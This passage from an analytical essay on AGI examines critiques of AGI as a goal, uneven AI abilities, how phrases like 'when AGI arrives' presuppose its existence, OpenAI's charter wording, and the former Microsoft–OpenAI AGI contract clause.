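The paper's example of a profit-driven goal is an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Press reports from December 2024 said the companies had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public charter does not mention profits, so the company appears to have had two definitions of AGI at the same time.

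Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, that the field pursue many goals by many methods, and that more communities and academic disciplines help choose those goals. A hospital laboratory following the first recommendation might aim for a program that finds 90% of a certain kind of tumour with no more than five false alarms per hundred scans. Anyone could then check whether the program met those targets and argue about whether they were good enough.

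They also answer the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. They admit that careful work such as the DeepMind levels may avoid some of the traps, but they still reject AGI as a goal for three reasons. First, people often adopt it because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the words "general" and "intelligence" will keep attracting hype, however carefully researchers define them. Third, a grand technological goal draws attention away from what people need. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

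The point about hype is plausible, because a definition in a technical paper has little effect on how salesmen use the word. The alternative goal, "benefiting human beings", is less convincing because it is at least as vague as "AGI". People who agree on the phrase may disagree completely about what it requires, so it risks creating the same illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that there are established methods for finding out whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods work for a particular product and its users, but they help less in choosing between, say, cheaper medicine and safer jobs.

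Recent results in mathematics give some support to both sides. The Riemann hypothesis was a highly specific goal, and a computer could check the proof. Yet Claude is a general-purpose model, not a program for number theory, so a company's pursuit of broad ability helped achieve a narrow aim.

AGI may be feasible even if it is a bad goal. A tower two kilometres high might be a terrible use of a city's money, but that doesn't determine whether engineers could build it.

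### Jagged abilities and the last 20%

If someone can solve advanced mathematical problems, we can safely assume that they can also do simple sums. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that we can't make such inferences about AI. Researchers at Apple, for instance, added irrelevant details to easy word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The size makes no difference, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Every model they tested did substantially worse when such details were added. Those models are out of date, but newer ones still have surprising weaknesses.

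Sarma and colleagues consider the objection that this unevenness makes AGI impossible to forecast or even to define. If a system is excellent at programming but poor at physical reasoning, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the results. They describe how Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human cognition into ten areas and gave GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. But any such total depends on how the areas are weighted. If each area counts for a tenth, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%.

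They reply that a demanding enough definition avoids this problem. If AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition is coherent however uneven a system's abilities are. Nobody has to decide how much a weakness in physical reasoning should count against a strength in programming, because the system must reach expert level in both. People still have to agree on what counts as a task, and the standard is much higher than ordinary human ability, since nobody is an expert at everything. A definition that requires only "most" tasks is closer to what many people mean by AGI, but people would again have to decide how much each task counts.

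Jaggedness does make progress towards such a threshold hard to interpret. Suppose a system is above human level on 80 of 100 tasks. Sarma and colleagues point out that it could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20. If those tasks involve less common programming languages and unusual file formats, a few months of further training might be enough. If they include learning a job over several months and repairing things in unfamiliar houses, the system may need methods that nobody has invented yet. Knowing that it had scored 70% a year earlier would not help much in telling these cases apart, because developers may have dealt with the easiest tasks first.

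A system that scores 80% on tasks may be able to do far fewer than 80% of jobs. If a job consists of ten tasks, and the system has an independent 80% chance of being able to do each one, the chance that it can do all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Real tasks are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but a few missing abilities can leave a system dependent on people in most jobs.

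Sarma and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the field lacks the right concepts. They compare it to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers do not yet agree on the right questions or on what counts as evidence. More data may not settle such a dispute. But they argue that it still matters what AI will be able to do, how much work it could automate and how soon, whatever the result is called. An accountant deciding whether to retrain needs to know which parts of accountancy a machine will be able to do in five years, and can ask that without defining AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities separately.

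More precise questions remove the vagueness, but they can still presuppose that a future machine will exist. Someone who asks "When will AI replace accountants?" names a fairly definite event and assumes that it will happen.

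## The argument that talk of AGI assumes AGI will exist

Critics say that people who discuss when AGI will come and what it will do take for granted that it will exist, which is the point in dispute. One could make the same complaint about the question of when AI will replace accountants, which assumes that it will. Nobody seems to have set this out as a formal argument, so any exact statement of it is a reconstruction. The fault could lie in the word "AGI", in the sentences people use it in, or in how they reason about the future.

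### The word

A reconstruction of the argument about the word goes like this:

1. "AGI" is the name of something.
2. A name has a meaning only if something bears it.
3. So anyone who uses "AGI" meaningfully assumes that AGI exists or will exist.

Linguistics gives the argument some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists names among the expressions that normally carry a presupposition. For example, someone who says "The author is Julius Seidensticker" assumes that there is such a person. "AGI" behaves rather like a name, since people say "AGI will arrive" without "an" or "the", as they might say "Christmas will arrive".

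But the second step is false. If it were true, nobody could say that a thing doesn't exist without contradicting themselves. "AGI will never be built" may turn out to be wrong, but it isn't a contradiction, and a sceptic who says it means the same thing by "AGI" as the people who disagree. Physicists likewise use the phrase "perpetual motion machine" to say that no such machine is possible.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell explained how such denials work in *On Denoting* (1905). He treated a name like "Apollo" as short for a description, such as "the sun-god". On this view, "Apollo does not exist" means that nothing fits the description. Likewise, someone who denies that AGI exists is saying that no machine matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. They are not talking about a particular machine that lacks only existence.

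In 1078 Anselm of Canterbury made a famous attempt to prove God's existence from a definition. He defined God as the being than which no greater can be conceived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, he reasoned that if such a being did not exist, we could conceive of a greater one that did. Since nothing can be greater than the greatest conceivable being, he concluded that it must exist.

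Gaunilo, a monk, replied that this reasoning would also prove that a perfect island exists. Immanuel Kant later objected that existence is not a property that a definition can add to a thing's other properties. He gave the example that a hundred real coins are no more numerous than a hundred imaginary ones, although only the real ones make their owner richer.

Both replies apply to AGI. Suppose someone defines "realised AGI" as an AGI that exists in 2030. Then "realised AGI exists in 2030" is true by definition, but only in the sense that anything that is a realised AGI exists in 2030. There may be no such thing. A definition does not even show that the thing defined is possible. "The largest prime number" has a clear meaning, but Euclid proved that there isn't one.

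No serious forecaster claims that the definition of AGI guarantees it will exist. The comparison also counts against the critics, because if defining AGI cannot bring it into existence, using the word as defined does not commit anyone to its existence either.

Other words may carry more of an assumption, such as "alignment", the task of making AI systems do what people want. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that treating alignment as the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical, not political. Some discussions of alignment do assume this, but the word does not require it. Developers also try to align chatbots that are already on sale, for instance by training them not to help with fraud, so we usually need the whole sentence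 to tell what a speaker is assuming.

### Sentences that assume a path or an arrival

"The path to AGI is long" sounds like a cautious remark, but it takes for granted that there is a path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends testing for a presupposition with more than denials and questions, because some inferences survive denial and then disappear elsewhere. This one survives all of the following:

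- The path to AGI is not long.
- Is the path to AGI long?
- Perhaps the path to AGI is long.
- If the path to AGI is long, investors will lose patience.

A speaker who says any of these normally assumes that AGI is reachable, though not that anyone will reach it. Someone who says "When AGI arrives, hospitals will change" also assumes that it will arrive. Saying "if AGI arrives" instead leaves that open.

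Philosophers disagree about what happens when the thing a speaker takes for granted does not exist. Russell's example was "The present King of France is bald", which he wrote when France was a republic. On his analysis, the sentence makes three claims:

- At least one person is now king of France.
- At most one person is.
- Whoever is king of France is bald.

With K for "is now king of France" and B for "is bald", this becomes

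∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx),

which can be read as "there is some x such that x is king, anyone who is king is x, and x is bald". Since there is no king, the sentence is false. But this seems to lead to a puzzle, because if "The king is bald" is false, "The king is not bald" ought to be true, and the king is not on the list of people with hair either. Russell joked that followers of Hegel, who love a synthesis, would conclude that he wears a wig.

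Russell's solution is that the denial "The king of France is not bald" has two meanings. It can mean that there is a king of France and he has hair, which is false, or that there is no bald king of France, which is true. A sceptic about AGI can use the second meaning and say, "No, the path to AGI is not long, because there is no path."

In 1950 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson rejected this analysis. He argued that someone who calls the king of France bald does not *state* that there is a king. The speaker presupposes it, and if there is no king, the remark is neither true nor false. If there is no path to AGI, the two theories give these results:

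| | "The path to AGI is long" | "The path to AGI is not long" |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | False | False on one reading, true on the other |
| Strawson | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

Neither theory fits every case well. In *Strawson*, a set of course notes, Cohen (2008) considers the main weakness of Strawson's view to be that it has to explain why a meaningful sentence sometimes has no truth value. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional account of descriptions* points out that Strawson's view is much less plausible for "The King of France is sitting in that chair". If the chair is empty, most people would call the sentence false. "The first AGI is running in that building" would likewise be false if the building were empty, but it is harder to know what to say about "The first AGI will be friendly" if there never is one.

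Russell and Strawson agree that "The path to AGI is long" cannot be true unless there is a path, so the argument about AGI does not depend on which of them was right. On either account, a sceptic who answers only "No, it isn't long" will sound like an optimist, and so has to explicitly reject the assumption that there is a path.

### How an assumption gets into a conversation

Listeners often accept an assumption without noticing it. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines what the players may do next. A conversation's "score" includes whatever the participants currently take for granted. In baseball, a batter may walk to first base after four balls (pitches outside the target area that the batter lets pass), and walking after three does not change the count to four. But in a conversation,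 if someone says something that requires a presupposition, it usually becomes part of the score at once, as long as nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation.

Mentioning something as though listeners already know it exists is usually harmless. When a colleague says "I have to collect my sister from the airport", people who had never heard of the sister accept that she exists, and it would be tedious to announce her first. But the same thing can happen when somebody at a meeting says "When AGI arrives, we'll need fewer lawyers". The others start to argue about lawyers, and after a few minutes the whole discussion depends on AGI arriving, although nobody has given a reason to expect it.

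This is a weakness in how people talk about AGI, but it has limits. Accommodation changes what the participants take for granted, but it doesn't change what will happen. The participants may not even believe what they take for granted, since Lewis allows that people sometimes presuppose things for the sake of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that accommodation tends to work only if the new information is not contentious or remarkable. For example, listeners would accept "I have to collect my sister" without comment, but not "I have to refuel my spaceship."

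The phrase "when AGI arrives" meets with fewer objections than one might expect given how much experts disagree about AGI. Listeners who don't know about the disagreement have no reason to object, and those who do may not want the trouble. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) recalls policy discussions in which people who doubted claims about AGI apologised for sounding like sceptics, and anyone who used different vocabulary marked themselves as an outsider. One person's recollections cannot establish how common this is or whether "when" changes what listeners believe. The second question requires experiments on wording.

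On Lewis's account of the word "the", the phrase "the path to AGI" can also suggest that present methods lead to AGI. Russell thought that "the", used strictly, implies that there is only one thing of the kind. Lewis replied that "The pig is grunting, but the pig with floppy ears is not grunting" can be true, although it involves two pigs. He concluded that "the pig" refers to whichever pig is most prominent in the conversation. In a conversation about language models, the most prominent path is the one companies are already on. Someone who hears "the path to AGI" there may come to take for granted both that AGI is reachable and that this path leads to it, and the second assumption is much more controversial.

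Grammar alone does not reveal what a speaker assumes. "Before" often introduces something the speaker takes for granted, as in "She called me before she left". But "The police defused the bomb before it exploded" does not imply that it exploded. Similarly, someone who hopes nobody ever builds AGI can sensibly say "Governments should agree on rules before anyone builds AGI". "Know" also carries a presupposition in some sentences but not others. "The investors don't know that AGI is impossible" suggests that it is impossible, but "I don't know that AGI is impossible" does not. Speakers can also avoid presupposing that a path to AGI exists by saying "If there is a path to AGI, it is long".

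### OpenAI's charter, sentence by sentence

The opening of OpenAI's 2018 charter is a good place to apply these distinctions because the company worded it carefully and people still quote it. In the table, "consider" means to mention AGI without any commitment.

| Wording | What OpenAI does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain" | Presupposes a timeline to AGI | The denial, "The timeline to AGI is no longer uncertain", still assumes one |
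| "throughout its development" | Presupposes that someone will develop AGI | Development can end in failure, as it has for many drugs |
| "by which we mean highly autonomous systems" | Defines AGI | A definition does not imply that anything fits it |
| a mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Suggests that AGI will exist, but does not strictly presuppose it | A fire brigade can have the mission of ensuring that fires do little damage, even if there is never another fire |
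| "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | Considers AGI, and asserts an intention | People can attempt the impossible |
| "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome" | Considers success by others | "If" leaves it open |

The phrase about the timeline comes closest to assuming that AGI will exist. When OpenAI calls the timeline uncertain, it most naturally means that it does not know *when* AGI will come, not that it doubts *whether* it will. But the phrase could also leave open whether AGI will come, since people also talk about the timeline for a merger that never happens.

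OpenAI does not assert in these sentences that AGI will exist. By contrast, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said at a White House press conference in January 2025 that "AGI is coming very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender 2025) quotes this remark at the start. Son's claim is far bolder than anything in the charter's opening, but it is easier to challenge, because a listener can reply "No, it isn't" and ask for his evidence without first having to point out a hidden assumption.

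heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published for OpenAI in April 2026 deal less with a future AGI and more with the present. According to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), mentions of AGI fell from 12 to two. OpenAI could mention AGI less often and still assume as much about it. The new principles also dropped a promise to stop competing with and start helping a suitable rival project if it got close to AGI first. That promise was conditional, so it assumed nothing about whether AGI would be built. Altman still writes of "other AGI efforts", which assumes that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but not that any effort will succeed.

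### Reasoning that drops the "if"

People can also assume too much in their reasoning even when they choose every word correctly. In *If and Then*, an article about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described this mistake among ethicists who discussed brain implants, greatly enhanced minds and even immortality. They would begin a sentence with "if" and a merely possible technology, then move on to a consequence that supposedly needed attention now. This made an improbable future look inevitable.

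His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But Nordmann says some enthusiasts drop the condition and treat anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing as complicit in murder. They apply the conclusion to people alive today, although the treatment does not exist and nobody has shown that it can.

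The same pattern, applied to AGI, might look like this:

1. People might build AGI.
2. If they do, it will cure diseases and make everyone rich, or else it may kill everyone.
3. So we must reorganise our laws, budgets and research around AGI now.

The third step does not follow without two further premises, one about how likely AGI is and one about what else people could do with the same effort. Someone who leaves them out is reasoning as though AGI were certain.

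As an example, Hanna and Bender report that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said people should not worry about the climate emissions of AI systems because AGI would solve climate change. The emissions are happening now, but the solution requires somebody to build AGI, AGI to find a remedy, and governments to adopt it in time. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all three would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. The true figures may be higher or lower, but Schmidt's advice makes sense only if the combined chance is high.

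Nordmann also warned about the phrase "if present trends continue". He quoted the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through electrical signals from the brain. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute some four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

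Two measurements cannot support that date, because exponential and linear growth both fit them exactly. Suppose natural speech runs at 150 words a minute, with six characters to a word and eight bits to a character, or 7,200 bits a minute. If the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would reach that rate around 2013. If it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would take until about 2760.

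The evidence about AI is much better than that, since METR has measured many models over several years. But the warning still applies to the forecast drawn from those measurements. Models would reach year-long tasks by the autumn of 2028 if METR's recent trend continued, and the forecast still depends on that condition however often people repeat the date.

Nordmann contrasted this with the response to global warming. There, he said, the public and politicians first made sure that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with an ethics for life under water. He did not object to thinking about the future, but he wanted people to replace the question "What will the future bring?" with "Why should we now accept this promise about the future?"

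Four recent critics make related complaints about AGI, though none uses Nordmann's terms. Hanna and Bender say that executives and investors describe AGI as if it were inevitable, while using the term so vaguely that it refers to no particular technology. O'Sullivan argues that executives who say "AGI is coming whether we like it or not" present a human choice as a force of nature. He thinks people who accept this stop asking whether anyone should build AGI. Salvaggio finds that people who consider AGI inevitable have shaped the vocabulary of AI policy, so those who disagree must use it too.

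These critics differ about motives. Hanna and Bender see talk of AGI as a cover for avoiding accountability, and O'Sullivan calls it a strategy for power. Salvaggio insists that most people who worry about AI risk are sincere. He worries mainly that belief in imminent AGI makes existing systems look more robust than they are, so people trust them too much. The reasoning would be equally bad whatever the motive, and a sincere speaker is probably harder to argue with.

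### Planning for something uncertain

The obvious reply is that people can prepare for AGI without assuming that it will exist. Suppose that a town has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would cost $50 million. A barrier that prevented the damage would save an average of

0.02 × $50 million = $1 million a year.

If the barrier costs $600,000 a year, it is worth having, although in most years no flood will come. People can vote for it without believing a flood will come. In general, preparing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss that preparation would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing.

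This answers the charge that anyone who plans for AGI must take it for granted. It does not fully answer Nordmann, because somebody still has to estimate p. He accused Nick Bostrom of skipping this step. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann called this an inference from uncertainty to equal probability. That is unfair to Bostrom's conclusion, since a possibility can be worth considering even if its probability is far below 50%. But Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out is no reason to put its probability at one half.

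A very large L makes the problem worse. If the loss is human extinction, or the gain is immortality, then p × L can be enormous even when p is tiny, and the formula will justify almost any expense. The whole argument then depends on p, which nobody can measure well. A planner who says "a 1% chance" is still treating AGI as uncertain, but may have no better grounds for 1% than for one in a million.

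The town should also consider what else it could do with $600,000. If repairing a dangerous junction would prevent $2 million of harm a year for the same price, the junction should come first. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, make this point against people who say that raising a concern that proves irrelevant does little harm, while being unprepared does much more. They say that ethicists have limited time and, while debating devices that might one day read thoughts, mostly overlooked existing brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which can also alter a patient's mood or even personality. O'Sullivan makes a similar comparison between hypothetical superintelligence and the warehouse workers whose movements software already controls.

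Whether attention to AGI crowds out attention to present harms is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by case. A philosopher who spends a year on AGI cannot spend that year on present harms in warehouses. But a method for detecting when an AI system deceives its users could help with both current products and any later AGI. Salvaggio himself calls anticipatory work important and says policies made in advance can prevent needless catastrophes, but he wants such work to start from what existing systems can do.

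Nordmann's criticism also has less force against AGI today than it had against mind-reading implants in 2007. He was writing about technologies that required breakthroughs nobody knew how to make. AI systems now complete long software tasks and prove famous theorems, so forecasters have some progress to extrapolate from. This makes it reasonable to consider AGI likely enough to plan for, though not certain.

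### Assuming a future on purpose

Some researchers openly assume a future technology as a method. K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology, coined the term "exploratory engineering" for the detailed design of machines that nobody can yet build but that known science seems to allow. An engineer in 1900 could have correctly calculated how fast a satellite must travel to stay in orbit if it could be launched, without having any means of launching one. Carlsmith similarly estimated how much computing power would probably be enough to match the brain "given the right software", without assuming that anyone will write it.

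Critics of exploratory engineering object that a consistent design is no evidence that anyone can build the machine if there is no known way to build it. They are right, but the objection applies only to people who treat the design as such evidence. Nordmann draws the same distinction, between feasibility and possibility in principle, when he separates what people can build from what merely obeys the laws of nature.

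A more radical proposal appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. *Proleptic Epistemology for Societal Impacts of AGI* takes its name from prolepsis, which means treating something in the future as if it had already happened, as when a film villain tells someone "You're a dead man." The paper argues that people who try to forecast a great change tend to overlook the present conditions that make it possible, because those conditions seem ordinary. It therefore recommends assuming that the future has arrived and looking back to see what in the present led to it, in order to learn about the present rather than to predict.

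Managers use a simpler form of this exercise. Before launching a product, a team imagines that a year has passed and the launch has failed, and everyone writes down why. The team is not predicting failure, but it may notice that nobody seems to have arranged for repairs. The exercise works because someone can then check whether the problem exists.

The proposal is more doubtful where it draws conclusions about history. According to the proposal, researchers who look forward treat concentrated power, workers who are no longer needed, weakened popular sovereignty and the loss of political agency as separate risks. Looking back from the assumed future is supposed to show that they are stages of one trajectory, which ends with rulers able to do without the people they govern. But if we assume the end point, almost anything that came before will look like a stage on the way to it. Someone in 1970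 who assumed that supersonic airliners would replace all others could have seen every long runway as a step towards that future. The method can suggest where to look for a connection between, say, automation and weaker democracy, but only evidence about the present can show that the connection is real.

There is nothing wrong with assuming AGI for a particular purpose, as long as the conclusion remains conditional on that assumption. A novelist, a safety engineer and a tax lawyer may all have good reasons to ask what would follow if AGI existed. The mistake Nordmann identified is to repeat the answer later without mentioning that it depends on AGI existing.

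### What the argument cannot show

Even when people do take AGI for granted, their assumption is not evidence for or against its feasibility. An inventor who said "when people fly" before 1903 and an alchemist who said "when I find the philosopher's stone" both assumed something that nobody had yet shown to be possible. Their sentences have the same form, but the inventor turned out to be right, while the philosopher's stone does not exist.

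Talking as if AGI will exist can still affect how much weight we give to other people's opinions. If a thousand people expect AGI because they keep hearing "when AGI arrives", their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence. The assumption may also influence funding and policy, whether or not it is true. But to show that AGI is not feasible, a sceptic has to argue about brains, computers and learning.

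Sceptics can also make an unargued assumption. "The myth of AGI is dangerous", "The myth of AGI is not dangerous" and "Is the myth of AGI dangerous?" all presuppose that AGI is a myth, which in everyday English means that it is false. Hanna and Bender use the phrase as their title, but their article mainly argues that the term is vague and that powerful people profit from it. Both points could be true even if AGI later arrived. "Myth" can also mean a story that shapes how people think, whether true or not, which is closer to how Salvaggio uses the word. Readers who take it in the everyday sense will accept more than the evidence supports.

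The argument changes if AGI is already here, as Chen and colleagues maintained in *Nature*. A speaker who assumes that AGI is possible would then be right. The phrase "when AGI arrives" would still be a mistake, but now because it assumes that AGI has not arrived yet. Most of the complaints about treating AGI as inevitable would no longer apply, because AGI would already exist.

This depends on the definition, however. Astra is at least an Emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale, but on the evidence so far it does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Somebody could therefore cite Astra as proof that AGI exists, and then claim that AGI will soon do most of the world's paid work. The first claim is true under the weaker definition and the second may be true under the stronger one, but building a machine that meets the weaker definition does not guarantee that anyone will build one that meets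 the stronger.

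## How expectations of AGI steer money, research and policy

Expecting AGI can change what people do, whether or not the expectation is justified. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast that engineers will build AGI can affect the outcome, because it may persuade people to fund the attempt.

The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described this process in 1993, and Mads Borup and colleagues discussed it in 2006 in a paper on the sociology of expectations, the study of how beliefs about future technology shape present decisions. As Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises their work, promising a technology brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Step by step, it can go like this:

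1. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable.
2. Investors provide money, and researchers move into the field.
3. The people who made the promise now owe results to those who paid. Rivals who are afraid of falling behind start projects of their own.
4. The extra work makes success more likely. If success does not come, the people involved have contracts, buildings and careers that make the promise costly to drop.

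The computer chip industry is a familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers planned their products around this prediction, partly because each assumed its rivals would keep up, and their spending helped make it true. The industry also expected processor speeds to keep rising steeply and spent money to achieve this, but speeds nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat.

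An expectation is self-fulfilling to the extent that holding it makes the outcome more likely. Suppose engineers would have a 10% chance of building AGI by 2040 on a small budget and a 40% chance on a huge one. If belief in AGI brought in the huge budget, it would raise the chance by 30 percentage points. If no budget could produce AGI by then, the expectation would be false however many people shared it.

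Governments have funded AI research on false expectations before. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars. Hopes of new military abilities and fear of Japanese competition drove the programme, which failed by its own standards. AI Now adds that progress then, as now, depended on scaling up computing power and data. Optimists can also use this comparison, because vastly more computing power and data have achieved a great deal since then.

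### Promises too distant to check

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI attracts "deep hype", which lasts much longer than ordinary hype. Investors may hurry to fund an ordinary new product, but within a few years everyone can see whether it works. AGI's promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future, so almost nobody can check the promise now.

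Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Vagueness helps a promise survive disappointment because a company that promises AGI can later change the date, the definition or the benefits, whereas a promise to cure a particular disease has failed if the patients stay ill.

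Belsunces Gonçalves introduces the term "sociotechnical fiction" for an imagined technology that people present with the authority of science, so that audiences do not recognise it as imaginary. One example is Demis Hassabis's suggestion that AGI could cure terrible diseases, find new sources of energy and let people colonise the galaxy.

According to Belsunces Gonçalves, promoters also describe AGI as both near and distant. If it is near, people must invest now, and if it is distant, nobody can blame the promoters for not having built it yet. The forecasts quoted in the paper fit this description unevenly:

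- In 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.
- In September 2024 Sam Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away.
- In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AGI could come as early as 2026, or much later.
- In June 2025 Hassabis said that it would begin to happen in 2030.

Some of these forecasts are easier to check than the theory implies. If "a few thousand" days means 3,000, Altman's expires in December 2032. Legg's date is only two years away, though a single 50% forecast cannot be clearly right or wrong. Amodei's is the hardest to test because "much later" sets no end date.

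Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that AGI works as a sociotechnical fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but elsewhere describes its feasibility as controversial. The argument cannot rest on both claims. If AGI is not feasible, every promise of it is false. If its feasibility is an open question, some forecasts of AGI may be hype while others are reasonable, and the theory does not distinguish between them.

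### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett examines how company leaders make a future look settled. He or she uses the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future to be reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea mainly by studying governments, such as South Korea's, which promoted nuclear power. Barkett applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic, which also describe a future for everyone but do not answer to voters.

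The study compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

| Move | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | The writer rejects grand prophecy, then makes one | Amodei criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan |
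| Teleological naturalisation | Choices by companies appear as the next stage of history | Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age" |
| Qualified acknowledgment | The writer admits a risk, and the optimism continues unchanged | Altman grants that the story will not be entirely positive, but calls the upside tremendous |
| Implicit indispensability | The future seems to need the company, though the writer does not say so | Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" can mean either humanity or the firm |

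Altman also writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", which presupposes that such a path exists. In Barkett's reading, the phrase makes an investment decision look like a discovery, because a path exists before anyone chooses to walk along it.

Because competitors have good reason to sound different, Barkett concludes that the similarity between Altman's and Amodei's essays comes partly from the position their companies share. Two essays are not enough to establish this. The two men may have imitated each other, responded to the same investors or believed similar things. Barkett accepts that such factors may explain part of the similarity and that no other firm is in quite the same position to serve as a comparison.

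The self-exemption move is also hard to avoid. If Amodei had predicted longer lives without reservations, critics could have called him grandiose, but because he stated some, Barkett treats them as part of the performance. Barkett's test is whether a reservation narrows the claims that follow. Amodei discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and a lack of data. Barkett thinks these mainly make Amodei's optimism look calculated, but another reader could reasonably think they narrow his claims.

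Barkett acknowledges that the study does not measure how readers responded. It shows how the essays present AGI, but not whether they persuaded anyone to invest, change a policy or believe that AGI was inevitable.

### The AGI clause

Contracts are stronger evidence than essays because they show what people agreed to pay. For almost seven years, AGI had a legal role in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI.

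When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in 2019, it said that an AGI would master more fields than any one person, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach, and would help to solve problems such as climate change. Microsoft would get a licence to OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, but not to AGI itself.

According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about that exception in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The exception became much more important as the technology improved and Microsoft built products with it.

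| Date | Role of AGI in the agreement |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The contract uses nearly the same definition as OpenAI's charter |
| 2023 | A further agreement reportedly adds a test of about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on AGI |

TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 2019 wording became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that a contract needs something more concrete. The profit test was more concrete, and its figure of $100 billion was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. But it measured profit rather than capability, so a brilliant system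 could fail if the company gave it away, and a narrow but very profitable system could pass unless it also had to meet the definition based on work. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to that definition.

Even the profit test required judgement, because it depended on whether OpenAI's systems could generate the money, not whether they had already done so. The two companies also had opposite interests in the answer. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October of that year, it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. If the payments were $5 billion a year and the companies disagreed by three years about when AGI had arrived, $15 billion would depend on the definition.

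The companies removed this problem on 27 April 2026. Under the current agreement, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

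The history of the partnership matches the sociologists' account fairly well. A promise that insiders considered fantastic helped attract money, the money helped produce better models, and those models made the promise more credible. But Microsoft did not need to believe in AGI, because it could hope to earn its return from software that helped people write emails and code. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion.

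### Capital spending in 2026

Amazon's investment in OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether funding depends on AGI. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that Amazon would pay $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or moved to go public.

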